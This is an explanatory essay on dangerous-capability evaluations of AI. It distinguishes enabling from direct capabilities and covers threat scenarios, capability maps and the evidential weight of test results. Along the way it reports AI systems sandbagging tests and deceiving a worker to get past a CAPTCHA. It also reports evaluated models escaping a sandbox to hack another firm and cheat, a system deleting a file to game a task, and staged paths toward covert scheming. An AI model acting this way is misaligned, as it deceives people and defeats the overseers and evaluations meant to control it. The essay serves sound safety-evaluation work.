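# Enabling and Direct Capabilities in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI

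## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and the two kinds of capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Evaluators give the model tasks that resemble harmful work, such as breaking into a computer network or planning how to grow a pathogen, and score how far it gets. The models are mostly large general-purpose systems, and their developers often do not know beforehand which skills a model will pick up during training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for testing such models for harm on a scale that few earlier tests had addressed, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

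Developers run many of these tests themselves, since their own staff know the model best and have the fullest access to it. Outside researchers and independent auditors run others. ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether either could spread and sustain copies of itself. Governments became involved soon afterwards. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) reports that the UK's AI safety institute worked with Anthropic on an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

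The results inform decisions about whether to start or continue a training run, whether to release a model and to whom, and how heavily to guard it against theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies under which a stated level of capability triggers new protective measures. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), providers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a risk assessment at each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes the typical use as an argument from inability, in which a low score shows that the model lacks the skills for serious misuse and therefore needs no safeguards. The strength of that argument depends on how well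 the test detects skills the model has.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and access

Capability here means what a model can do when evaluators try hard to bring out its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, includes prompting, tools and further training, and it can change the result a good deal. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to write out its reasoning could significantly raise performance.

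Propensity is what a model tends to do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats capability as the upper bound on a model's behaviour and propensity as its default behaviour. A model that writes an attack tool at a criminal's request has a dangerous capability but no tendency to defy its user. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* likewise notes that a model can be dangerous while behaving as its user intends. In practice, propensity can distort measurements of capability, because a model that tends to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, will get a capability score that is too low. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, ranks behaviour of this sort among the major practical obstacles to safety testing.

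Shah and colleagues test safeguards separately from capabilities. They first test a model without safeguards to learn whether safeguards are needed, and then have a red team (people who attack a system to find its weak points) try to defeat the safeguards to learn whether they suffice. A refusal in a capability test is weak evidence of inability, because a determined user may find a way around it.

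Capability is also distinct from access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, meaning its authorisation to use them. A model that can write working attack code but has no network connection has the capability and lacks the affordance. Developers seem to give access less thought than they should. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes many company frameworks as concentrating on capabilities and propensities, and treating affordances and the setting of use less systematically.

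The idea of a "dangerous capability" is arguably confused. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that most capabilities can be dangerous in some application, and that writing malware is better described as an ordinary capability put to a dangerous task. Most people could do a great deal of harm but don't. This objection to the term seems right, though the tests are still needed. It means that anyone who calls a skill dangerous has to say what the danger is. CSIS's definition does this fairly well by counting a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

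### Enabling and direct capabilities

A threat scenario is a written account of who causes which harm, by what steps, and with what help from the model. A direct capability is the ability to carry out the harmful act in the scenario, or to help decisively with it. An enabling capability is a skill that makes it more likely that a model has, or will soon have, a given direct capability.

Pistillo and Stix give the example of a burglar, which can illustrate all the main terms. The direct capability is getting into a vault and removing its contents. Locksmithing, knowledge of lock mechanisms and a steady hand are enabling capabilities. Owning a drill is an affordance, being willing to steal is a propensity, and the guard at the door is a safeguard. To find out whether the burglar is a threat, an evaluator could give him a practice lock, which is a proxy test, a safer or cheaper substitute for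 testing the harmful act. The evaluator could also build a mock vault with an alarm and let him attempt the whole job, which is an end-to-end test. If he has the tools and is willing to steal but doesn't understand the lock, the lock is his bottleneck, the step that most limits whether the harm can happen. A manual that gets him past it gives him uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the new help (in AI evaluations, the model) than with the tools they already had.

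Because the definitions are tied to a scenario, the same skill can be enabling in one scenario and direct in another. Picking a lock is a direct capability for a thief who only wants the bicycle chained up outside the bank, because it is nearly all the theft requires. The skills worth testing also depend on what the actor already has. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which an official fears that software developers employed at critical infrastructure, with no training in computer attacks, might use an AI system against their own employer. The testing plan leaves out general programming skill, which these insiders already have, and also leaves out research on the target from outside. The developers lack a way to move from one machine to others inside the network while running malicious code, so Gekker and colleagues would test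 that. They suggest setting the danger level at code that spreads in this way and does damage 10% of the time.

### Sorting the 2023 list

The field's best-known list of dangerous capabilities is a table of nine entries by Shevlane and colleagues. They note that most are "offensive", useful for exerting influence or threatening security, while some would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. This distinguishes the capabilities by purpose rather than by how close each is to the harm, and the table lists enabling and direct capabilities together without labelling them. The classification below uses the definitions above.

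Cyber-offense and weapons acquisition are the clearest direct capabilities. A model that finds a flaw in a system, exploits it and pursues its objective inside while evading detection has carried out an attack, and one that gives workable instructions for a biological weapon has helped decisively with making it. But each category combines several abilities, some less direct than others. Finding a flaw is only part of most attacks, and weapons acquisition also covers scientific discoveries that make new weapons possible but are several steps from any use.

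Self-proliferation is the ability to break out of a local environment, earn money, buy computing power and run further AI systems. It is a direct capability if the feared outcome is a model operating beyond anyone's control, and an enabling one if the feared outcome is something the model would do afterwards. Developers have made this distinction differently. Pistillo and Stix report that Anthropic has treated self-replication, exploiting software flaws and deceiving humans as among several simpler precursors to a broader threshold for autonomy.

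Long-horizon planning, the ability to carry a plan through many dependent steps, is the clearest enabling entry because it does no harm by itself and is useful for nearly everything. The definition of dangerous capabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, closely matches the other eight entries but omits planning. By contrast, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists making and executing plans among the capabilities relevant to losing control of AI, though it notes that experts disagree about which combination or level of capabilities such a loss would require.

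Situational awareness is also an enabling capability. It includes a model's ability to tell testing from deployment and its knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and the harm would come from what the model did with them. How much it matters is less clear. Google DeepMind has argued that a misaligned AI would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the cited sources support a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. AI development is also enabling, since the harm would come from the systems the model built or improved. It would be a direct capability in a scenario where runaway automated research is itself the catastrophe.

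The remaining entries are hard to classify. Persuasion and manipulation is direct when the harm is mass manipulation of opinion, and enabling when the model persuades an employee to reveal a password. Deception is direct in a fraud and otherwise mostly enabling. Political strategy is the hardest to classify. Shevlane and colleagues describe it as the modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence, which sounds direct if the scenario is a seizure of power. But their example is a high score in forecasting competitions, and forecasting well is different from governing.

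Shevlane and colleagues also left out skills they considered generically useful, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they granted that these might matter. These skills are enabling by the definition used here. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) takes a wider view and counts coding, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following among the competencies for self-replication. It is hard to see where such a list should stop. Taken far enough, it would include general capability, the common factor that explains why models that score well on one test tend to score well on most others.

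This mixing of the two kinds of capability has carried over into regulation. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code lists offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to evade human oversight as examples of the same kind of risk source.

### Other words for related ideas

No standard source appears to define "enabling" and "direct" capabilities as a pair. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) uses "enabling capability", but contrasts it with the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the resilience of society, so the term also covers direct capabilities. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, comes closer to the distinction in a remark on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It says the benchmark measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability but does not directly test abilities such as discovering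 elite "zero-day" flaws, which are still unknown to the software's maker.

"Precursor" is the most common term. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) uses it to describe an assumption behind many arguments that a system is safe, namely that evaluators will see precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones develop. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a developer uses low-cost benchmarks to check "pre-hazard" thresholds.

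| Term | Where it occurs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*; Open Philanthropy | Order in time: the skill should show up first |
| Precursory capability | Pistillo and Stix | Necessity: without the skill, the act is impossible |
| Component | Pistillo and Stix | Part and whole: the skill is a piece of the larger ability |
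| Enabling capability | Tse and colleagues | A contrast with setting, threat source and resilience |
| Proxy | Shah and colleagues | A measurable stand-in for real-world harm |
| Pre-hazard threshold | METR | A cheap first check, well below the danger level |

"Base capability" is not an established term in this sense, and it is easily confused with "base model", the usual name for a model before the training that prepares it for release.

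Pistillo and Stix define a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, meaning one that is necessary. Locksmithing would fail this test for vault theft in general, because a burglar could bribe the guard for the combination instead, but it still makes the theft more likely. An enabling capability is defined in terms of probability, so the term can include skills that help without being necessary.

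### Why evaluators separate the two

A direct test can be dangerous, illegal or too expensive to run. For example, nobody can responsibly have a model help release a pathogen to see whether it succeeds. Tests run entirely on computers can also cause real harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS, which recounts the incident, concludes that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce real military systems or advanced laboratories. Gekker and colleagues point out that making a cyber test safer by cutting off the internet also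 makes it less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

Direct tests may also reveal a danger too late, since they come out positive only once the harmful ability exists. Reporting adds more delay. Pistillo and Stix note that the EU's AI Act gives a provider up to two weeks to notify the authorities of a high-impact capability, and that OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-4o nearly three months after the model became available. They want developers to report the simpler skills as soon as internal tests find them. Whether those skills come first is an empirical question, and Shevlane and colleagues caution that some capabilities emerge only at larger scale. A developer who relies on early signs therefore needs a safety buffer, a margin between the score that triggers action and the level judged dangerous.

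The third reason is diagnostic. Gekker and colleagues observe that under pass/fail scoring, a model that simulates 90% of a procedure correctly but fails at the last step scores zero. That score may be right for a model acting alone, but it could be badly wrong for a model advising a person, because the person may be able to do the last step or hire someone who can. Zhang and colleagues' cyber benchmark, which Gekker and colleagues discuss, therefore reports both whether the model completes a task unaided and its average success on the subtasks. With the second figure, an evaluator can see which part is missing and ask who might supply it. The evaluator can organise that question with a capability map, a diagram of the capabilities a threat scenario needs and how they depend on one another.

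Capabilities need to be tested together even when each has been tested separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. Grey and Segerie give the example of situational awareness and deception, each of which can look manageable when measured alone. A model with both could recognise a test and hide how it would behave in deployment. In most cases, Gekker and colleagues recommend a mixture of scopes, from single sub-capabilities to a complete cyber operation.

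## How one capability can make another more likely

An enabling capability is defined in terms of probability. Let E be the skill an evaluator can test and D the direct capability in the threat scenario. In the weakest version of the definition, E enables D when models with E are more likely to have D than models without it, or P(D given E) > P(D given not E). Skills come in degrees, so a model "has" a skill when it scores above some chosen level.

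Philosophers have used much the same inequality to define causation, but they add the condition "all else being equal", which the weak definition omits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, the central idea of these theories is that causes raise the probability of their effects under this condition, and much of the work has gone into making it precise.

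### Why the weak definition is too loose

Almost any skill satisfies the weak definition, because general capability raises scores on nearly everything. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Its twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, retrieval from long documents, instruction following and paid professional work. Among the 96 model configurations with a score on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data come from the same leaderboard operator, so the two results are only partly independent.

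None of these benchmarks tests a harmful act, but harmful abilities probably follow the same pattern, at least where they depend on reasoning and code. If so, skill at retrieving facts from long documents and skill at following instructions would both count as "enabling" a model to break into a power station's network. A recent release date isn't a skill, but it would meet the same criterion, since Zhu found that it explained about half of the variation in the leading factor.

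There may be exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found only positive correlations, but the correlation between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge was just 0.04. That analysis accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so the figure is weak evidence that the two skills are independent.

The inequality is also symmetric. If E raises the probability of D, then D raises the probability of E, because both statements mean that the two occur together more often than they would if they were independent. So under the weak definition, the ability to steal records from a network counts as enabling the ability to write short programs. The definition doesn't help an evaluator decide which skill to test first.

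The definition is too strict in one respect, because an evaluator can apply it only if some models lack E. English-language email fraud depends on the ability to read English, but practically every large language model has that ability, so the evaluator has nothing to compare them with. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the general point that theories of this kind work only when the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, since deterministic relationships leave some probabilities undefined.

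### Five relations

An evaluator therefore needs to know why E and D tend to occur together. At least five explanations are possible, and a test result means something different under each. The table assumes that the test of E is accurate.

| Relation | What a pass on E shows | What a fail on E shows |
|---|---|---|
| D strictly requires E | D is possible; weak evidence for it | The model lacks D |
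| D requires E together with other skills (AND) | Little while other parts are missing, a lot if E was the last one | The model lacks D, whatever its other scores |
| E is one of several routes to D (OR) | Strong evidence for D, if that route is enough | Little, because another route may work |
| E makes D faster or cheaper | D is more likely within a given time and budget | The model may still have D at a higher cost |
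| E only accompanies D | The model is probably capable in general | The model is probably less capable in general |

One capability can be strictly necessary for another. Pistillo and Stix give an example from scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers do not share. An AI system cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can first reason that other people can affect it. Necessary skills differ in breadth, so passing a test for one can be more informative than passing a test for another. In Pistillo and Stix's burglary example, many actions require good hand-eye coordination, while locksmithing leads to more specific skills such as picking locks. A burglar who means to pick the lock needs both, but learning that a suspect is a locksmith narrows the search far more than learning that he has good hand-eye coordination.

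Self-replication has several required parts, and a model that lacks any one of them cannot do it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list getting money and computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. They reported in September 2025 that models could already start up cloud servers and, where security was simple, copy out their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The same models had trouble with identity checks and with building installations that would keep running. Passing a test for one part matters more as models gain the other parts. Gaining one part makes little difference when three are missing, but gaining the last one could complete the capability.

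Evaluators who multiply capability scores together may assume without noticing that every capability is necessary for harm, because a zero for any one makes the product zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that this assumption needs a justification specific to the pathway. A single action can do lasting damage even if the system cannot keep operating afterwards, and a system with no direct access to tools can still cause harm through people who act on its output.

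In an OR relationship, any one of several capabilities is enough. For example, a model can break into a company's network if it is good at either finding flaws in software or persuading employees to hand over passwords. If it fails a test of flaw-finding, the evaluator has learned little without also testing persuasion. Failure on every possible route would rule out a break-in, but lists of routes are seldom complete. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that scored an AI system on whether its output matched the contents of a certain file. The system got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and returning an empty output, a route the task's designers had presumably not thought of.

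A model that reads a program line by line may eventually find the flaw in it. If it can also write scripts that search the code for suspicious patterns, it will probably find the flaw sooner and for less money. The scripts are helpful but not necessary, unless the attack only works before the software's maker releases a fix. Whether a skill is necessary therefore depends on how the scenario states the deadline and budget. Gekker and colleagues include skills that allow "substantial scaling" among those most worth testing, and they mention time limits as a way to adjust a test's difficulty. A time limit can make a merely helpful skill look necessary, so it is better to record how long the model took and what the attempt cost.

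Two capabilities can rise together without either causing the other. A falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it, because low pressure produces both. Sober notes that a probabilistic theory can mistake a correlate for a cause unless it accounts for such common causes. In AI, the common cause is often general capability. A model's scores on graduate-level chemistry questions and on hacking exercises may rise together, even though knowing chemistry doesn't help it hack. The chemistry score can still help predict the hacking score, but removing the model's chemistry knowledge would not make it worse at hacking, and training it on chemistry alone would raise only its chemistry score.

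A better definition is that capability E enables capability D when, among models of about equal general capability, those with E are more likely to have D. This excludes skills that only accompany D. Applying the definition requires statistics that hold general capability constant, and some variation between models must remain after that. Zhu's results suggest that a little does, because with the best-fitting statistical methods, several factors predicted scores on a withheld benchmark somewhat better than a single general factor did. If every model has a skill, the data cannot show whether it enables D, so the evaluator has to reason from what the task involves.

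### Why a pass and a fail are unequal evidence

Suppose a direct capability D strictly requires an enabling capability E. A model without E then cannot have D, but many models may have E without D. The more of these there are, the less a pass on a test for E raises the probability that a model has D. If nearly every model without D has E, a pass is almost no evidence of D, while a fail is still close to decisive evidence against it.

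Process tracing, a social science method for testing explanations of particular events, has terms for this asymmetry. According to the evaluation reference site BetterEvaluation, failing a "hoop test" eliminates an explanation, while passing supports it without proving it. Passing a "smoking gun test" provides sufficient evidence for an explanation, and passing a "straw-in-the-wind test" provides weak support that would also fit other explanations. A test for a capability that D requires is a hoop test. A test for a route to D that is sufficient by itself is closer to a smoking gun test, and a test for a skill that merely accompanies D is a straw-in-the-wind test.

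"Eliminates" is too strong in practice. A contribution to *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* points out that in Bayesian reasoning one is never completely certain that an explanation is true or false, so "necessary" and "sufficient" are too categorical. AI evaluators have a more specific reason for caution, because a model can fail a test of E and still have E. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Gekker and colleagues note that changes as small as code style or a few irrelevant details can alter a model's success rate, and they recommend several overlapping tests of the same skill. Failure on one task might be bad luck, but consistent failure across many varied tasks, after serious elicitation, is much better evidence that the model lacks the skill.

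Passes can be misleading too. In one hacking exercise that Gekker and colleagues discuss, the model was supposed to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. It wrote out a command and its correct output without running anything, then submitted the answer. The exercise had been in its training data, so the pass was evidence of memory and provided little evidence of whether the model could solve a new problem of the same kind.

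A developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous should look for a capability that the harm requires and that few models have, then try hard to get the model to pass a test of it. Easy tests of necessary skills take little work, but capable models soon pass them all, and the tests can then no longer help show that a model is too weak. A developer who wants early notice of danger needs different tests, in which a pass is evidence of danger.

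### The same skill under different harms and actors

Whether a capability is direct or enabling depends on the harm being considered, even when the model and its test score stay the same. The ability to find flaws in software is a direct capability if the harm is the sale of exploits, which are working methods of attack. A model that finds a flaw and shows how to use it has done nearly everything that matters, and a person can handle the sale. If the harm is the theft of a hospital's patient records, the model still has to enter the network, reach the machine that holds the records and copy them out unnoticed. Flaw-finding is then an enabling capability, and only one of several ways into the network, since a stolen password might make the flaw unnecessary.

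The labels also depend on who is acting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists separate factors for different pathways to catastrophe. For an autonomous system acting against its developers' intentions, the list includes capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, along with the degree of misalignment and the weakness of safeguards. The list for misuse by a person omits autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, presumably because a system can amplify what its user can do without acting much on its own. The paper warns, however, that omitting a factor from a shortened list does not prove it irrelevant.

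An expert intruder who plans an attack herself and asks a model for one difficult piece of code doesn't need a model that can plan. So failing a planning test is strong evidence that a model couldn't carry out an attack alone, but almost no evidence that it couldn't help her. Helping may also require skills that acting alone does not. For example, a model that helps a novice has to explain the work clearly to someone who can't spot its mistakes.

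Uplift also depends on what the person already has, which is the baseline for measuring it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) includes open documents, search engines and ordinary software in that baseline. If a search engine already supplies a piece of knowledge the harm requires, a model that also supplies it adds little, because the person can get it without the model.

Tools can fill gaps in the same way. Gekker and colleagues observe that a model with internet access can look up a software flaw that it never met in training. Failing a test without internet access is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do for an attacker who gives it access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that evaluators should often assess the complete deployed system, including the model's controlling software, memory, tools and credentials. This seems right for a test of D, but in a test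 of E, evaluators can't tell from a pass whether the skill belongs to the model or to something attached to it. Running the test both with and without the tools would help.

### Deception, long-horizon planning and AI research

These three capabilities are hard to classify, which makes them a useful trial of the distinction.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, is ambiguous about whether deception requires perception, planning and performing. Its abstract describes these abilities as "required" for deception, but a diagram caption describes them as abilities that "correlate" with it. A model that fails a good planning test cannot deceive if deception requires planning, but it might if the two only correlate.

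Whether deception requires planning depends on what counts as deception. Under the survey's functional definition, a signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender gains or could gain from the action. A single flattering reply could meet this definition. Grey and Segerie trace such flattery to training that rewards answers people already agree with, so it doesn't seem to require much planning. Keeping up a false story for weeks while people check it almost certainly does. Planning is therefore probably necessary for sustained deception but not for a brief lie, and a test of "deception" will be hard to interpret unless its designers specify which kind it measures.

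Deception can also be the enabling skill. Grey and Segerie recount a well-known case in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and persuaded a freelance worker to solve it by claiming to have impaired vision. Failing a test of deception would not show that a model is unable to get past CAPTCHAs, because it might read the puzzle itself or find someone willing to solve it without being lied to.

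**Long-horizon planning.** A model acting alone needs to plan for almost any long operation, but how well it must plan depends on the operation. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks lasting weeks. A model that loses its way after two days would fall short of that, but could still carry out an intrusion that takes an afternoon. It makes little sense to say that a harm requires planning without saying how much.

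Passing a planning test is less informative than failing one, because planning has so many uses. *AI Deception* notes that project management and scientific research depend on it. Developers want models to do such work, so they will keep improving models' planning whether or not anyone intends harm, and a growing number of harmless models will pass.

**AI research.** *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as a possible "risk amplifier" that is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. Existing models could cause harm without it, and faster research might also strengthen defences. AI research is therefore most like the skills that make D faster or cheaper.

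Skill at AI research mostly raises the probability that a later model will have D, whereas the other enabling skills raise the probability that the model under test has it. An evaluator could correctly find that the present model lacks D even though its research is shortening the time until a successor has D. The research has this effect only if the model's proposals are real improvements, developers put them into use, and the improvements matter for the harm in question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes improving the infrastructure used to train AI, which AI systems have done, from open-ended self-improvement, which its cited results do not establish. A good score on a research test supports an uncertain forecast about future models.

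### The objection that the line is arbitrary

One could object that the line between enabling and direct capabilities is arbitrary. Stealing patient records looks like a direct capability, but thieves usually steal records to commit fraud or blackmail. If blackmail is the harm, the theft is only an enabling step. Conversely, entering the network that holds the records is itself a harm if the scenario ends there. Any direct capability can become an enabling one if someone describes a further harm, even if the model stays the same.

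Whether a capability is enabling or direct depends on the harm being considered, but evaluators can still distinguish the two once they specify that harm. For example, if the harm is the theft of hospital records by an outsider with ordinary skills, whether finding security flaws completes the theft or only contributes to it is a factual question. Some cases will remain borderline because how decisively a capability helps is a matter of degree.

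The choice of harm can also be self-serving. A developer whose model is very good at finding flaws could choose record theft as the scenario, describe the skill as merely enabling, and never consider the sale of exploits. Choosing the harm before testing makes this harder, if someone other than the developer reviews the choice. Gekker and colleagues argue similarly that experts should agree on the danger level while designing an evaluation, because disputes do far more damage once the results are in. Considering several scenarios for the same skill would also help, but it would add work. Shah and colleagues say that turning an abstract capability threshold into a relevant set of tests already takes an enormous amount of threat modelling.

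## From a threat scenario to a map of capabilities

Once evaluators have stated a harm, they have to decide which skills to test. Most break the harm into steps, work out which abilities each step needs, and write tests for those abilities. Suppose the harm is that an outsider steals customer records from a company's network. A rough capability map for this harm has three steps: getting into the network, either by sending an employee a deceptive message or by exploiting a flaw in the company's software; moving from the first machine entered to the one that holds the records; and copying the records out.

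Researchers have proposed several ways to draw such maps and turn them into tests. The proposals have different starting points, and the arrows between capabilities do not always mean the same thing.

### Stating the harm and the actor

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision that the results will inform, before they describe any threat. In their case of software developers who might attack the infrastructure they work for, they ask whether the official making the decision will rely on the test results alone, and whether experts will interpret the results or an automatic system will return a verdict. They assume that experts will interpret them, and that the official cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in her own jurisdiction. Narrowing the scope this way saves a good deal of work, because evaluators don't have to write a scenario about a nuclear plant, for example,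 if the state has none.

They then narrow the threat, because the worry that AI will help experts build cyber weapons that previously only states could build is too broad to test. The evaluator adds a class of targets, a time frame and other details. In one of their examples, a security expert with a personal grudge uses an AI system to write malware as advanced as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and attacks a reactor with it.

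*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter formula, in which each scenario consists of an actor, a method of attack and a target. The scenarios are part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Here the argument is that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of computer attacks. In one scenario, a technical person without security training looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model would give too much help if it raised that person to the level of the next tier of attacker, which the paper calls a cybersecurity apprentice. In the records example, the actor could be an outsider with ordinary computer skills and the target a company with ordinary defences.

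*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk pathway modeling" instead of "threat modeling" because some scenarios have no attacker. The paper lists a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk, and then draws a flowchart of the causal pathways that lead to concrete harms.

This kind of flowchart also includes conditions that testing the model cannot settle. For example, the employee has to open the message, and the records have to be on a machine that the thief can reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which describes the path to a catastrophe as often extremely complex and involving many elements outside the model. The developer therefore tests whether its model "uniquely" enables the essential part of the path. Even a model that made record theft much easier for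 thousands of people would not meet this demanding condition, because a skilled thief could manage without the model.

### Choosing the capabilities that matter

Even a simple theft involves many skills, including reading, typing commands and knowing roughly how companies arrange their networks. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing only the capabilities that would make a critical difference to the attacker. They expect these to be bottlenecks, skills for the hardest parts of the work, or skills that let an attack grow substantially in scale.

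These classes overlap, but they can lead to different tests for the same scenario. Suppose the outsider writes convincing messages but gets lost once he is inside the network, so movement is his bottleneck. Finding a new software flaw may be the hardest step for most people, but he doesn't need one because his messages already get him in. Writing a tailored message to every employee at a thousand companies would not help him at any single company, but it would increase the number of thefts. An evaluator who cares about this thief should test movement, and one who cares about total losses should probably test bulk message-writing as well.

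The evaluator also has to decide how finely to divide the skills. Gekker and colleagues point out that finding software flaws could count as one capability or as several, one for each type of flaw. They advise choosing whichever division makes testing efficient and suits the decision at hand. The choice affects the result, because a model might do well on "writing malware" but badly on writing code that evades the three most common security products.

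Gekker and colleagues' procedure produces a short list of capabilities, each with a danger level. They want danger levels that are convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and leave experts little room to dispute whether a model has crossed them. These requirements are sensible, but they offer them as practitioners' advice and note that they still need to be validated experimentally. The bigger limitation is that a list does not show how capabilities combine. If a model is good at extraction and poor at everything else, an evaluator cannot tell from the list alone whether to worry.

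### Drawing the dependencies

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, put the dependencies at the start of the process. They think most dangerous-capability evaluations follow four steps, though evaluators seldom write all of them down:

1. Draw a graph of the relevant capabilities and how they affect one another.
2. Choose a suite of tasks, each of which measures one or more of those capabilities.
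3. Run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task.
4. Combine these into an overall probability that the model has the capability at the top of the graph.

The graph is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its links are arrows and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Without this restriction, the fourth step could be circular, with the probability of one skill depending on a second skill whose probability depended on the first. However, real skills can reinforce each other, and the graph can't fully represent this. A model that is good at finding flaws can build better tools, and better tools help it find flaws, but the graph can include only one of these arrows.

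Balesni and colleagues let an arrow stand for either a dependency or an influence, but the arrows don't show whether a step requires all the capabilities leading into it or just one. In the records example, arrows run into "entry" from "deceptive message" and "software flaw", and either skill is enough. Arrows run into "theft" from entry, movement and extraction, and the thief needs all three. Whoever draws the map has to add a rule at each point where arrows meet to show which case applies.

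*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal proof of what goes wrong without such a rule. In the ordinary graphs Spera considers, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is sufficient for the second. Suppose a thief is already inside the network, and the graph has just three nodes: movement, extraction and theft. Neither movement nor extraction alone produces a theft, so the graph can't have an arrow from either one to theft. Without those arrows, however, the graph implies that a model with both skills cannot steal the records. Adding them would create the opposite error, because the graph would then imply that a model with only one of the skills could steal the records.

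A directed hypergraph solves this problem because a single arrow can start from a set of nodes and takes effect only when the model has every capability in the set. Here one arrow runs from the pair {movement, extraction} to theft. The evaluator starts with the capabilities a model has, adds whatever the arrows allow, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In this example, the evaluator adds theft only if the model starts with both movement and extraction. Alternative ways to gain a capability get separate arrows. The whole company example needs three arrows: one from message to entry, one from flaw to entry, and one from {entry, movement, extraction} to theft.

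Spera's main conclusion is that parts of a system can each pass a safety check but be dangerous together. For example, an AI agent that can only move through the network and another that can only extract data can together commit the theft. He also looked for joint requirements in 900 examples of AI systems using several tools, drawn from two public collections, and found them in 42.6%. The examples were ordinary tasks rather than attacks, and an automated rule identified many of the requirements, so the figure is only a rough indication that joint requirements are common.

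The proof is correct but narrower than it may sound. Spera concedes that an ordinary graph also works if someone adds an artificial node meaning "movement and extraction together". His result doesn't refute Balesni and colleagues either, because their arrows do not have to mean sufficiency. Most importantly, the evaluator decides what an arrow means. Several arrows into one node are alternatives if arrows mean "sufficient" and joint requirements if they mean "necessary", so the graph can express only one of the two. A hypergraph can express both, but in its basic form it treats every skill as present or absent, so it cannot represent a model that can move through one practice network in five.

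### Putting skills in order

Pistillo and Stix link a skill to a dangerous capability only if the skill is necessary for it. Their zoning taxonomy places these "but for" skills on a gradient that ends at a red line, the level of risk they treat as unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They took the idea from event trees, which engineers use to describe threats to nuclear plants. They intend the zones to guide when developers alert governments.

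They use scheming as their example. In the first zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. In the next zones, it can reason that overseers exist and can affect it, then that its goals differ from theirs, and then that it is less likely to succeed if they discover those goals. In later zones, it can pursue goals covertly, first in general and then under strong oversight. In the last zone before the red line, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

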